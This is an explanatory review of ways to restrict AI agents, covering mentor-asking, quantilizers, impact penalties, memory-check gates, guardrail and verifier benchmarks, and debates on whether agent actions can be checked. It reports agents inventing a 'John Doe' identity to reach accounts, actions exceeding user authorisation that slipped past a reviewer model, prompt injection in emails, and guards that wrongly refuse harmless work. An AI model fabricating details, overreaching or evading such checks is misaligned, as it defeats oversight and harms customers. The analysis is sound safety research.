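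The agent also has to recognise which situations are similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. A 3.1 mm spot looks much like a 3 mm one, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares spots by size will not ask for help when it should. They argue that a better description would treat the two spots as different, and that the agent only needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations, though they accept that this is still difficult.

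Finally, the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. The mentor doesn't have to understand the agent's proposal, which helps when nobody can check it, but does have to know what to do instead. If there is no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest it may be better not to use an agent at all.

### Assuming the worst

An agent can also decide when to ask a mentor by comparing how well it expects the mentor to do with how well it would do itself in the worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible world models and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

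For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two. A bold action scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while a cautious action scores 0.6 and 0.5. The agent picks the cautious action because its worst score is higher, even though the bold action has a higher expected score. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and picks the bold action.

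To decide whether to ask the mentor to act, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It asks if this estimate beats its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

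They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a given type of event unless the mentor has already caused one. The designers don't need to specify the event, so the result covers accidents that nobody has thought of. It also covers good events, so the same pessimism may prevent the agent from ever finding a new kind of cure.

The mentor doesn't have to spot dangerous plans, which matters because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, people may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. The main drawback is that nobody can build this agent as described. Its set of models must include the true one, and calculations over such a general set may be infeasible. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

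### When people stop reading the requests

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the thousandth answer is as good as the first. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's behaviour to change, but matching a tired mentor isn't very reassuring. People who approve requests seem to become less careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97 per cent of its permission requests, compared with the 93 per cent Anthropic reported earlier in the year.

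Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads them. A study with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

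People stop reading approval requests because almost all of them are harmless and reading them takes time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything without reading is right 999 times and, at ten seconds per request, saves almost three hours. An operator who makes the agent ask more often for safety mostly adds harmless requests, which makes the user less likely to notice the dangerous one.

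Many users turn off requests for approval. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Asking less often, but about larger decisions, may work better, since users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. However, they may have rejected many of these plans because they wanted something different, not because they had noticed a danger.

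Anthropic now has a model review the actions by default on several of its plans. The model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study, and its performance didn't decline during a session. These are the company's own figures, published in support of its product. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users, but that doesn't explain why they got worse as the requests accumulated.

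The reviewing model needs a default too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after a block the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person. If nobody is available, the system ends the process, which could leave a migration half finished.

In tests, an early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

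### Choosing among the things people already do

If there is no time to ask, the agent can use what trusted people have done before as a guide. It could imitate them, or it could be a quantilizer, which tries to do somewhat better than imitation at a limited extra risk. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

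A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often experienced clerks would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of these at random. Its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the original distribution.

To see why, suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, one of which is harmful. Choosing at random among all of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random among the best-looking 1,000. Even if the harmful action is among them, the chance of picking it is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the original risk. An agent that always takes the best-looking action would certainly cause harm if the harmful action looked best.

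The operator only needs to know that the clerks rarely take harmful actions, not which actions those are. The guarantee also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make an action worse. *When to use quantilization* defends a related assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

How much performance this sacrifices depends on how rare the best actions are. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, imitation scores 0.5 on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 scores 0.995, and the best action scores 1. But if only one of the 100,000 actions solves the problem, the quantilizer picks it only once in 1,000 attempts. Setting *q* to 1 in 100,000 would make it choose that action every time but raise the limit on harm to 100,000 times the baseline, which is no protection.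 MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm, so no other method can avoid this trade-off without further assumptions.

The guarantee weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63 per cent. The guarantee weakens further when harm requires a sequence of unusual steps. Suppose an accident requires three steps, and a clerk takes each one independently once in 1,000 times. The clerk would then cause the accident once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take each step one time in ten, and so cause the accident once in 1,000 attempts, which is a million times as often as the clerk. Applying the method once to the whole plan would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but this requires a trusted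 distribution of whole plans.

### Limiting how much an action may change

An impact limit allows unfamiliar actions provided they change little. The difficulty is measuring change, since deleting one file may matter more than editing a thousand. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, measures how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For each of these goals, the agent compares how well it could do after the action with how well it could do after taking no action. The penalty here is the average size of the difference, and the agent maximises

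reward − λ × penalty,

where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

For instance, an agent that needs disk space could delete an archive for a reward of 1.0 or compress it for 0.8. The other two goals are restoring old files and running the payroll. Deleting the archive lowers the attainable score for restoring files from 0.9 to 0.1 but doesn't affect the payroll, so the penalty is 0.4. Compressing it lowers that score only to 0.85, so the penalty is 0.025. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.6 for deleting and 0.775 for compressing, so the agent compresses the archive. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.96 and 0.7975, so it deletes the archive.

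The result also depends on the baseline. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalised for changes that other people make and may undo a colleague's work. If it compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it could prevent a server from crashing and then crash the server to reduce its penalty. Comparing each action with inaction at that moment avoids these two problems. But an agent driving on a motorway would crash if it did nothing at a bend, so steering round the bend would count as a large impact.

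Almost every useful action, such as paying a supplier or curing a patient, has some impact, and the penalty doesn't distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones. A strict limit may therefore stop the agent from doing its job, while a looser one may allow harm about as large as the benefit. The limit could apply only to certain areas, an option MIRI mentions for quantilizers, but then someone must know which areas to protect.

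To calculate an impact penalty, the agent has to predict the action's consequences. If the evaluator can't check the action, it can't check that prediction either. Physical and financial caps, such as a card's spending limit, don't depend on the prediction. They are probably the most useful impact limits at present, though they cover only the kinds of harm someone has thought to cap.

### Acting on an old address

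Sometimes the evaluator can't judge an action because the available information may be out of date. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a delivery address 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but not something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so its age and source aren't enough to determine what the agent should do.

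Suppose the address has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, refusing to ship costs 10 euros, and a check costs 1 euro and is right 90 per cent of the time. If a wrong delivery costs *D* euros, shipping without a check has an expected cost of 0.2*D*. Checking first costs

1 + 0.02*D* + 2.60.

The middle term covers the 2 per cent chance that the address is wrong and the check misses it. The last term covers the 26 per cent chance that the check reports a problem, in which case the agent refuses to ship. Shipping without a check is therefore cheapest when *D* is below 20 euros, and checking is cheapest between 20 and 320 euros. Above 320 euros the agent should refuse without checking, because the check isn't reliable enough to make shipping worthwhile.

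Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a gate based on this principle. It identifies the memories an action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. If no further check is worthwhile and the remaining risk is too high, it blocks the action. They tested it on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, and repeated the test three times.

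| Method | Tasks completed | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 68.23% | 68.75% | 0 |
| Run all usable checks | 74.58% | 28.02% | 1.98 |
| Choose checks in advance | 72.34% | 6.82% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 73.91% | 7.03% | 1.22 |

The method that ran all usable checks did more checking than AMV-Guard but caused four times as much harm. One important difference is that it didn't weigh the remaining risk before going ahead. Much of the harm would not show up in success rates alone. The two percentages in the first row add up to more than 100, so some cases counted as both successful and harmful.

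At AMV-Guard's main setting, an approved action ran in 44.17 per cent of the cases used to assess the gate. In another 31.83 per cent, the agent received feedback and then finished without running an approved action, for example because the task was already done. The gate refused in the remaining 24 per cent. This explains how the agent could complete 73.91 per cent of tasks even though an approved action ran in fewer than half of the cases.

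The gate let through none of the harmful actions counted in its score, yet 45 of the 640 cases (7.03 per cent) ended in harm. In 40 cases, the agent's first proposal was already the wrong action or misread the user's intention. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the gate's score because accurate memories can't fix such a mistake, but they included them in the overall harm. Even if all 40 ended in harm, at least five other cases did too. Those probably involved actions that the agent proposed after revising its plan, because the gate's score counts only harmful first proposals.

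A simpler version performed worse in AppWorld, another simulated environment. The gate let through harmful actions in 7.89 per cent of the cases used to assess it. The agent completed 28 per cent of its tasks, compared with 35.5 per cent when it always went ahead, but these figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. Both environments count only the harms their designers modelled, which don't include reputational damage or delayed effects.

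## Measuring what a restriction costs

AMV-Guard, the gate that checks whether an old memory is safe to act on, increased the number of tasks an agent completed in one simulated environment and reduced it in another. An operator therefore has to measure how a restriction affects the completion of tasks like their own, preferably by running the same agent with and without it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes this comparison on three benchmarks. Its guardrails reject every call that breaks their rules, so the researchers count violations only in the runs without guardrails. They compare task completion with and without them. One of the benchmarks, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks involving medical records, and none of them gives the agent a reason to break a rule. Tasks like these can show how much a restriction reduces task completion, but not how many violations it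 prevents.

### What to count

Some tasks become impossible because they need an action that the restriction bars. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules a program can enforce. One instruction was to authenticate the user before doing anything else. A language model at first translated this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no task could start.

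The compiler catches this kind of mistake, but a rule that works as intended can also block a necessary action. In a simulated bank, the compiled rules allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, so they block a bill payment the user has requested if the account number appears only in the bill. In tests without attacks, task completion fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

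False rejections also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *StepGuard* (2026) examines 307 false alarms from a trained guard model and finds that 43.6 per cent were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9 per cent of safe tasks without a guard and 45.2 per cent with a guard that raised false alarms 26.8 per cent of the time. Showing the guard the agent's camera image reduced false alarms to 18.1 per cent and raised completion to 50.7 per cent, but also made it easier for attacks to get through.

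Some refusals are not due to the restriction. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that an agent with the policy in its instructions but no separate guard rejected about 9 per cent of harmless requests. The agent also made forbidden calls in 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke them.

The operator also needs to know how many bad actions the evaluator accepts. *OSGuard* (2026) tests models as evaluators of single actions on a computer. A Claude model gave the right verdict on 57.1 per cent of the clearly unsafe actions that an agent proposed, and a guard built for this kind of work did so on 35.2 per cent.

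The time and computation needed for checking depend heavily on the evaluator. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change, average running time rose by 74 per cent. Their own compiled rules take microseconds. Developers often don't report how much time or computation checking takes. Of six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one had a reported delay in milliseconds. People also have to write the rules. For *Soteria* (2026), this took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output.

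Finally, the agent may not finish its task after a rejection. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 300 runs of a coding agent with learned guardrails. The guardrails made 129 runs safer, but the agent left harmless work unfinished in 29 of these and in another 26 runs that became no safer. The average cost per run rose by only 2.5 per cent, so measuring cost alone would have missed most of this loss.

### The safe success rate

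The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. For each of *n* tasks, let *r* be 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 otherwise. Then

safe success rate = (sum of *r* × (1 − *v*) over all tasks) / *n*.

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 30 of those 80, its success rate is 80 per cent and its safe success rate is 50 per cent.

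The share of bad actions that the evaluator blocks is a poor measure of how well a restriction works. Suppose an agent proposes the same forbidden refund four times, and the evaluator blocks it three times and then lets it through. The evaluator has blocked 75 per cent of the bad actions, but the refund has still gone out. The share also ignores legitimate tasks that the restriction prevents, so an evaluator could reach 100 per cent by refusing everything.

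The ordinary success rate can also hide violations, as it hid harm in the tests of AMV-Guard. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) audited 1,368 runs in a simulated online shop with no policy enforcement beyond the shop's own tools. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of these still received full marks because the scoring depends mainly on the final state of the database. The safe success rate would count these 13 runs as failures only if the list of violations included this rule.

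### The verifier-tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent serves simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks) and an online shop (115 tasks). The study tested two fairly small, freely downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, called Tool-Calling, the model's actions run immediately. In Triad, the same model plays three roles, first planning the next step, then proposing an action, then verifying it. If the verifier rejects the action, the model can revise it. Triad-Safety works the same way but also gives the verifier the company's rules. Each model attempted every task three times in each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

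An agent committed a violation if it changed something before verifying the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, or used made-up details such as a customer number. The table gives the results, with average tokens per episode in thousands.

| Model and tasks | Arrangement | Success rate | Safe success rate | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
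| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 32.5 |
| | Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 86.3 |
| | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Tool-Calling | 21.2% | 0.0% | 32.1 |
| | Triad | 20.0% | 0.0% | 82.0 |
| | Triad-Safety | 21.5% | 0.6% | 83.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 58.3 |
| | Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 130.2 |
| | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 128.7 |
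| GLM-4-9B, retail | Tool-Calling | 4.9% | 2.6% | 52.9 |
| | Triad | 5.5% | 4.4% | 114.3 |
| | Triad-Safety | 5.5% | 2.9% | 107.7 |

The verifier reportedly intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate exceeded 5 per cent in only one setting. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Sah and colleagues call the extra computation and longer conversations the verifier tax. After a rejection, the agent went on to succeed in 21 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, and in almost none on retail tasks. They conclude that the verifiers detect violations well but the agents can't find an acceptable alternative.

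### Did the verifier cause the failures?

In the table, the safe success rate was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without a verifier. Adding one raised the rate slightly in six of the eight comparisons and left it at zero in the other two. Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but these figures don't support that.

The verifier's instructions also let through an important source of violations. In one retail episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted the invented identity and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier would probably not have stopped the search, because its instructions required it to approve searches for a customer's identity. By the study's count, GPT-OSS-20B used made-up details in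 93.7 per cent of its retail episodes.

The 94 per cent interception rate apparently leaves out most of these fabrications. GPT-OSS-20B had 1,035 retail episodes, 690 of them with a verifier. If 93.7 per cent of all 1,035 contained a violation, at least 625 of those with a verifier did. To intercept 94 per cent of bad calls, the verifier would have had to block about 16 for each one that ran, or about 10,000 in these episodes alone. The whole study recorded only 2,414 sequences of rejections, and over 95 per cent of them were a single rejection. Sah and colleagues also define the interception rate as a share of proposed calls in one passage and as a share of episodes in others.

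The restriction wasn't strict either, because after three rejections in a row the agent's last proposal ran anyway. This mattered little, since it happened in only 28 episodes and counting them all as failures would have changed the outcome of just one.

The low success rate after a rejection mostly reflects how rarely these models succeeded at all. In the two arrangements with a verifier, they completed 21.3 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7 per cent when the only problem was a rejection. The near-zero retail figure is even less informative, since for GPT-OSS-20B it appears to be based on three safety rejections. On airline tasks, the same model recovered from 8 of 25 such rejections (32 per cent).

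Triad uses the extra tokens for planning as well as checking, and the study didn't test an agent that plans without a verifier. The same small model proposed and judged each action, so the study didn't test a stronger or independent verifier either. GPT-OSS-20B also helped check the labels that determined which episodes contained violations.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. They give this rating because the finding comes from one study on one benchmark, the study's reporting has limitations, and they found no independent replication. On two other benchmarks, agents also complete far fewer tasks safely than they complete overall, but those benchmarks measure this differently. The study is good evidence that two small models with a weak verifier rarely complete these tasks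 safely, but it provides little evidence about how many tasks a capable agent could still complete under a sound restriction.

### Tests with stronger models

Palumbo and colleagues ran perhaps the closest test with stronger models. They translated τ²-bench's airline and shop policies into logical rules, and their system, FORGE, checks each action against those rules before the agent takes it. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it.

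The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. Running time rose by less than 7 per cent and cost by less than 4 per cent. The agent still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs (76.5 per cent) and 108 of the 131 retail runs (82.4 per cent) in which FORGE blocked at least one action. These agents were evidently much better than the two small models at finding another way to complete a task.

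The gain on airline tasks came from the cases where FORGE intervened. Where it had blocked something in at least one of a model's four attempts at a task, average success was 69.7 per cent with FORGE and 38.6 per cent without it. Where it had blocked nothing, success was 84.8 per cent with or without it. Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 per cent with FORGE, an exception to the overall gain.

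Palumbo and colleagues use a program to do the checking and don't report a safe success rate, so their work doesn't replicate the verifier-tax study. The rules may also be fragile. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the published airline rules, at least in an earlier version, check the conversation for listed keywords and can fail when a customer words a request differently.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, obtained similar gains on the airline tasks with four short programs that check proposed changes. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a second set of runs gave almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

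Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the program that checks cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another of the four programs was right only 5 per cent of the time, so it blocked about 19 acceptable actions for each bad one. An operator who looked only at the overall improvement would not notice this. Yu and colleagues found a similar fault with little effort by replaying their rules on recordings of an unrestricted agent. In runs that completed the task, one rule would have blocked 95.9 per cent of the calls it applied to.

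These restrictions probably raised success because the airline's tools don't block forbidden changes. An agent that cancels a non-refundable booking fails the task, and blocking the cancellation gives it another chance. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, and Reddy and colleagues found that their programs added little there.

A small model can benefit too if the checks are good. With Yu and colleagues' compiled rules, the share of a 26-billion-parameter model's changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. The number of changes that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, so the rules seem to have removed mainly the bad ones. But with Llama-3.3-70B, the number of changes that followed the policy fell from 54 to 26, although task success improved.

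### Stricter rules for the same agent

Restrictions that guard against instructions hidden in emails and documents have hindered agents more. Palumbo and colleagues tested several on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent, which also reread the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Restriction | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
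| Only tools that a model selects from the user's request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules on where an action and its details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rules also prevent the agent from sending confidential data to unauthorised recipients. Compared with the rules on origins, they reduced successful attacks by 0.3 percentage points and task completion by 29.3 percentage points. The advantage in security disappears if one leaves out attacks whose tool calls were all blocked, which AgentDojo can count as successes. Attacks then succeed 0.2 per cent of the time under the rules on origins and 0.3 per cent under the strictest rules. GPT-4o is an old model, and Palumbo and colleagues designed the rules on origins themselves, but the comparison holds the agent and the tasks constant.

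### A thousand invoices

An invented example shows how an operator could weigh lost tasks against prevented harm. A firm has 1,000 invoices to pay. An unrestricted agent pays 960 correctly and makes 10 harmful errors, such as paying a fraudster. A restricted agent pays 780 correctly and makes 1 harmful error. People deal with the remaining invoices as they did before. Each correct payment by an agent saves 10 euros, and each harmful error costs *h* euros. The two agents are then worth

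unrestricted: 9,600 − 10*h*

restricted: 7,800 − *h*.

These are equal when *h* is 200 euros. The firm should use the restricted agent if an average error costs more than that, and the unrestricted one if it costs less.

Suppose a new model reduces the unrestricted agent's harmful errors from 10 to 4 and everything else stays the same. The unrestricted agent is now worth 9,600 − 4*h*, and the restricted and unrestricted agents are worth the same when an error costs 600 euros. If an error costs 400 euros, the restriction was worthwhile with the old model but no longer is.

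The cost of checking also raises the threshold. If checking costs 50 cents per invoice, the restricted agent is worth 500 euros less, and with the original error rates the threshold rises from 200 to about 256 euros.

The firm can't make this choice from the safe success rate, which counts a payment to a fraudster the same as an invoice left for a person. The rate is 96 per cent for the unrestricted agent and 78 per cent for the restricted one, whatever an error costs. The firm has to count harmful errors separately and estimate their cost. Because these errors are rare, it also needs a large test. An agent that makes 1 error in 1,000 invoices could easily have a true rate of 5 in 1,000, which would raise the threshold against the original unrestricted agent from 200 euros to 360.

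### Measured costs by type of restriction

The table lists the drawbacks found in the tests described so far. For CaMeL, it uses the range that Yu and colleagues give for the system's main evaluation.

| Restriction | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 10.3 points fewer tasks completed |
| Rules on the origin of actions and data | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 21.2 points fewer tasks completed |
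| No consequential action after untrusted text | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 50.5 points fewer tasks completed |
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | AgentDojo, six model configurations | 3 to 32 points fewer tasks completed |
| Programs checked by a compiler (TACIT) | Software repairs, one model | 1.6 points fewer tasks completed |
| Sandbox with monitoring | OpenAI's research runs that use tools | About 20% more computation for the monitoring |
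| Company policy enforced by a program | τ²-bench, three strong models | No average loss of tasks, under 7% more time |
| Small model verifying its own actions | τ-bench, two models | 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, including planning |
| Comments and revision (JevAct) | τ²-bench and BFCL | No average loss of tasks |
| Proof with each action | No trial with an agent doing real work | Unknown |
| Solutions that a weaker model can check | School mathematics | About 20 points lower accuracy |
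| Checks on old memories (AMV-Guard) | ToolSandbox and AppWorld | 5.7 points more tasks completed in the first, 7.5 fewer in the second |

Only the first three rows can be ranked against each other, because only they come from the same agent and the same tasks. The other rows use different units, and there is no general way to convert tokens into lost tasks. The restrictions also guard against different dangers. Rules against AgentDojo's hidden instructions often block legitimate work that depends on the same text, whereas blocking a violation in τ²-bench can let the agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. A restriction can therefore appear to reduce performance very little because it fixes some of the unrestricted agent's failures.

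## Whether restricted agents can compete with unrestricted ones

A firm that restricts its agent gets slower work or fewer completed tasks, and its competitors may not restrict theirs. Christiano and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, when they considered avoiding AI systems that select plans humans can't understand. They argued that if searching for such plans is a very effective use of powerful AI, there may be strong incentives to build systems that do it, and someone may deploy one despite significant risks. Christiano and colleagues would rather strengthen the evaluator, because the AI could then search just as hard for good plans.

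Firms with restricted agents might lose business and drop the restrictions. A separate worry is that a single unrestricted agent could do enormous harm even if almost everyone else restricts theirs. Cheaper restrictions help with the first problem but only partly with the second. A bank whose agent pays fraudsters loses its own money, so it has a reason to keep a restriction that its rivals have dropped. A company whose agent attacks other people's computers bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to keep its restrictions.

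### From giving advice to taking action

The strictest restriction short of switching an AI off is to let it give advice and leave every action to a person. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect people to replace such tools with agents.

The first disadvantage of restricted agents is speed. According to Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. Human review therefore becomes a bigger handicap as agents get faster. Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes for a task and review adds 10, or 17 per cent. If a new agent needs only 6 minutes, the task takes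 16 minutes with review, and a competitor who uses the same agent without review finishes 2.7 times as fast.

At some point the person may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes this happening in advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, even misclicks.

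The second reason is that acting helps an AI learn and think. It can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by not acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The same reasoning made the loss from restriction at least zero in the earlier formula, and it has the same weakness here. A firm must choose among actual agents, which make mistakes, and some do better when a program blocks their worst actions, as three strong models did on the airline's bookings.

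Both arguments are stronger against an AI that can only give advice than against one that can take checkable actions. A solver can check a transfer in under a millisecond, so the check hardly delays it. Many of the choices that make Gwern's agents more intelligent, such as which part of an image to examine, change nothing outside the computer, so an operator has little reason to forbid them. Someone who works in high-frequency trading points out that the industry's programs are among the most autonomous in use, yet firms tightly limit the actions they may take.

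There is demand for agents, though. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, says that AI companies are working on agents because it makes business sense and because users want them. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

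### Are checkable actions enough for the most important tasks?

A fast check is of little use if nobody can check the actions that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, argued in 2022 that people couldn't check any "pivotal act", meaning an action large enough to prevent others from building a dangerous AI. He reasons that an AI capable of such an act would have worked out things that people don't know, so they couldn't use their own knowledge to predict the results. He thinks that an AI whose actions people can fully understand beforehand must be much weaker than people in the field where it acts. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to somebody from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

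Part of this doesn't follow, because understanding an action after somebody has explained it is often much easier than thinking of it, just as checking the factors of 8,051 is easier than finding them. So an AI could be far better than people at finding good actions while proposing only actions that people can check. The air conditioner is a harder case because a thirteenth-century observer doesn't know enough about how the world works to understand it. The observer could still switch the machine on and feel the air, but people can't safely try out an act that might kill everyone if it goes wrong.

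Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. It takes less skill to recognise a good computer-science paper than to write one, and less to verify a theory in physics than to devise one. Software is easier to check than to write if the reviewer can use it, ask for explanations and get good tests from the author. Christiano thinks checking is easier even when the producer is trying to deceive the checker. If somebody designed a computer chip that only looked useful, recognising a sound argument against the chip would be much easier than designing the chip.

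In most of these examples the reviewer can test something that already exists, but an evaluator has to judge an action before the agent takes it. Christiano's reply is therefore most convincing for programs, designs and proofs, which an agent can produce in a sandbox for people to examine there. It is less convincing for a series of messages to a foreign government, which nobody can try out first.

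John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes the general claim. In his view, the hard part of most expert work is knowing which questions to ask, so a person without the expertise can't judge the result either. Somebody who hires a programmer may check that the program runs without thinking to ask whether anyone else could modify it. Wentworth also imagines a product that fails if any of 100 workers makes a mistake. If it fails, a worker who built one of the connectors may never learn whether that connector caused the failure.

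In another of his examples, Wentworth is buying a fridge and wants the one that best serves his long-term values. He doesn't know how to write a formal test for this, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help. Results about which problems a computer can check quickly don't settle the dispute, because they apply only to problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

Wentworth's fridge example is weaker against restricting an agent than against Christiano. Some of the difficulty comes from Wentworth's uncertainty about his own values, which a restriction isn't meant to resolve. The evaluator can also check that a fridge fits the kitchen, costs less than 800 euros and can be returned within 30 days, without having to show that it is the best one. The agent can then use everything it knows to choose among the fridges that pass. The product with 100 parts is a more worrying example, because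 an evaluator that can't trace failures to their causes can't learn from them which actions to reject.

These everyday examples mostly involve people who want the work to be good. Mistakes are harder to find when somebody has hidden them, and even honest ones can last a long time. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. But an evaluator has an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because it can reject anything it finds hard to follow. Writing code can be easier than checking someone else's because the writer can stick to methods they understand, while the checker has to follow whatever methods the writer chose. A restriction can require the agent to use only methods that the evaluator understands.

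### Plans in which people are hard to fool

A middle position is to accept only the types of plan in which people are hard to fool. But there are probably other types in which people would wrongly feel sure they could spot a trick, so an evaluator's confidence in a particular plan is weak evidence that the plan is good. A better test would be to have skilled people and AI systems design bad plans of the same type, then count how many the evaluator accepts, though a more capable AI might find tricks that none of the testers thought of.

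One debated plan is to have an AI write a textbook on how to make AI safe. Supporters argue that a group of experts searching for flaws for months would be much harder to fool than one person reading it for the first time. Sceptics answer that people often find an argument compelling and realise much later that it was wrong, and that a superintelligence might write a very good fake. The review would also take a lot of work, since 20 experts working for six months would put ten person-years into one decision. That is practical for a textbook that may decide everyone's future, but not for an agent's daily work, and competitors may not wait six months.

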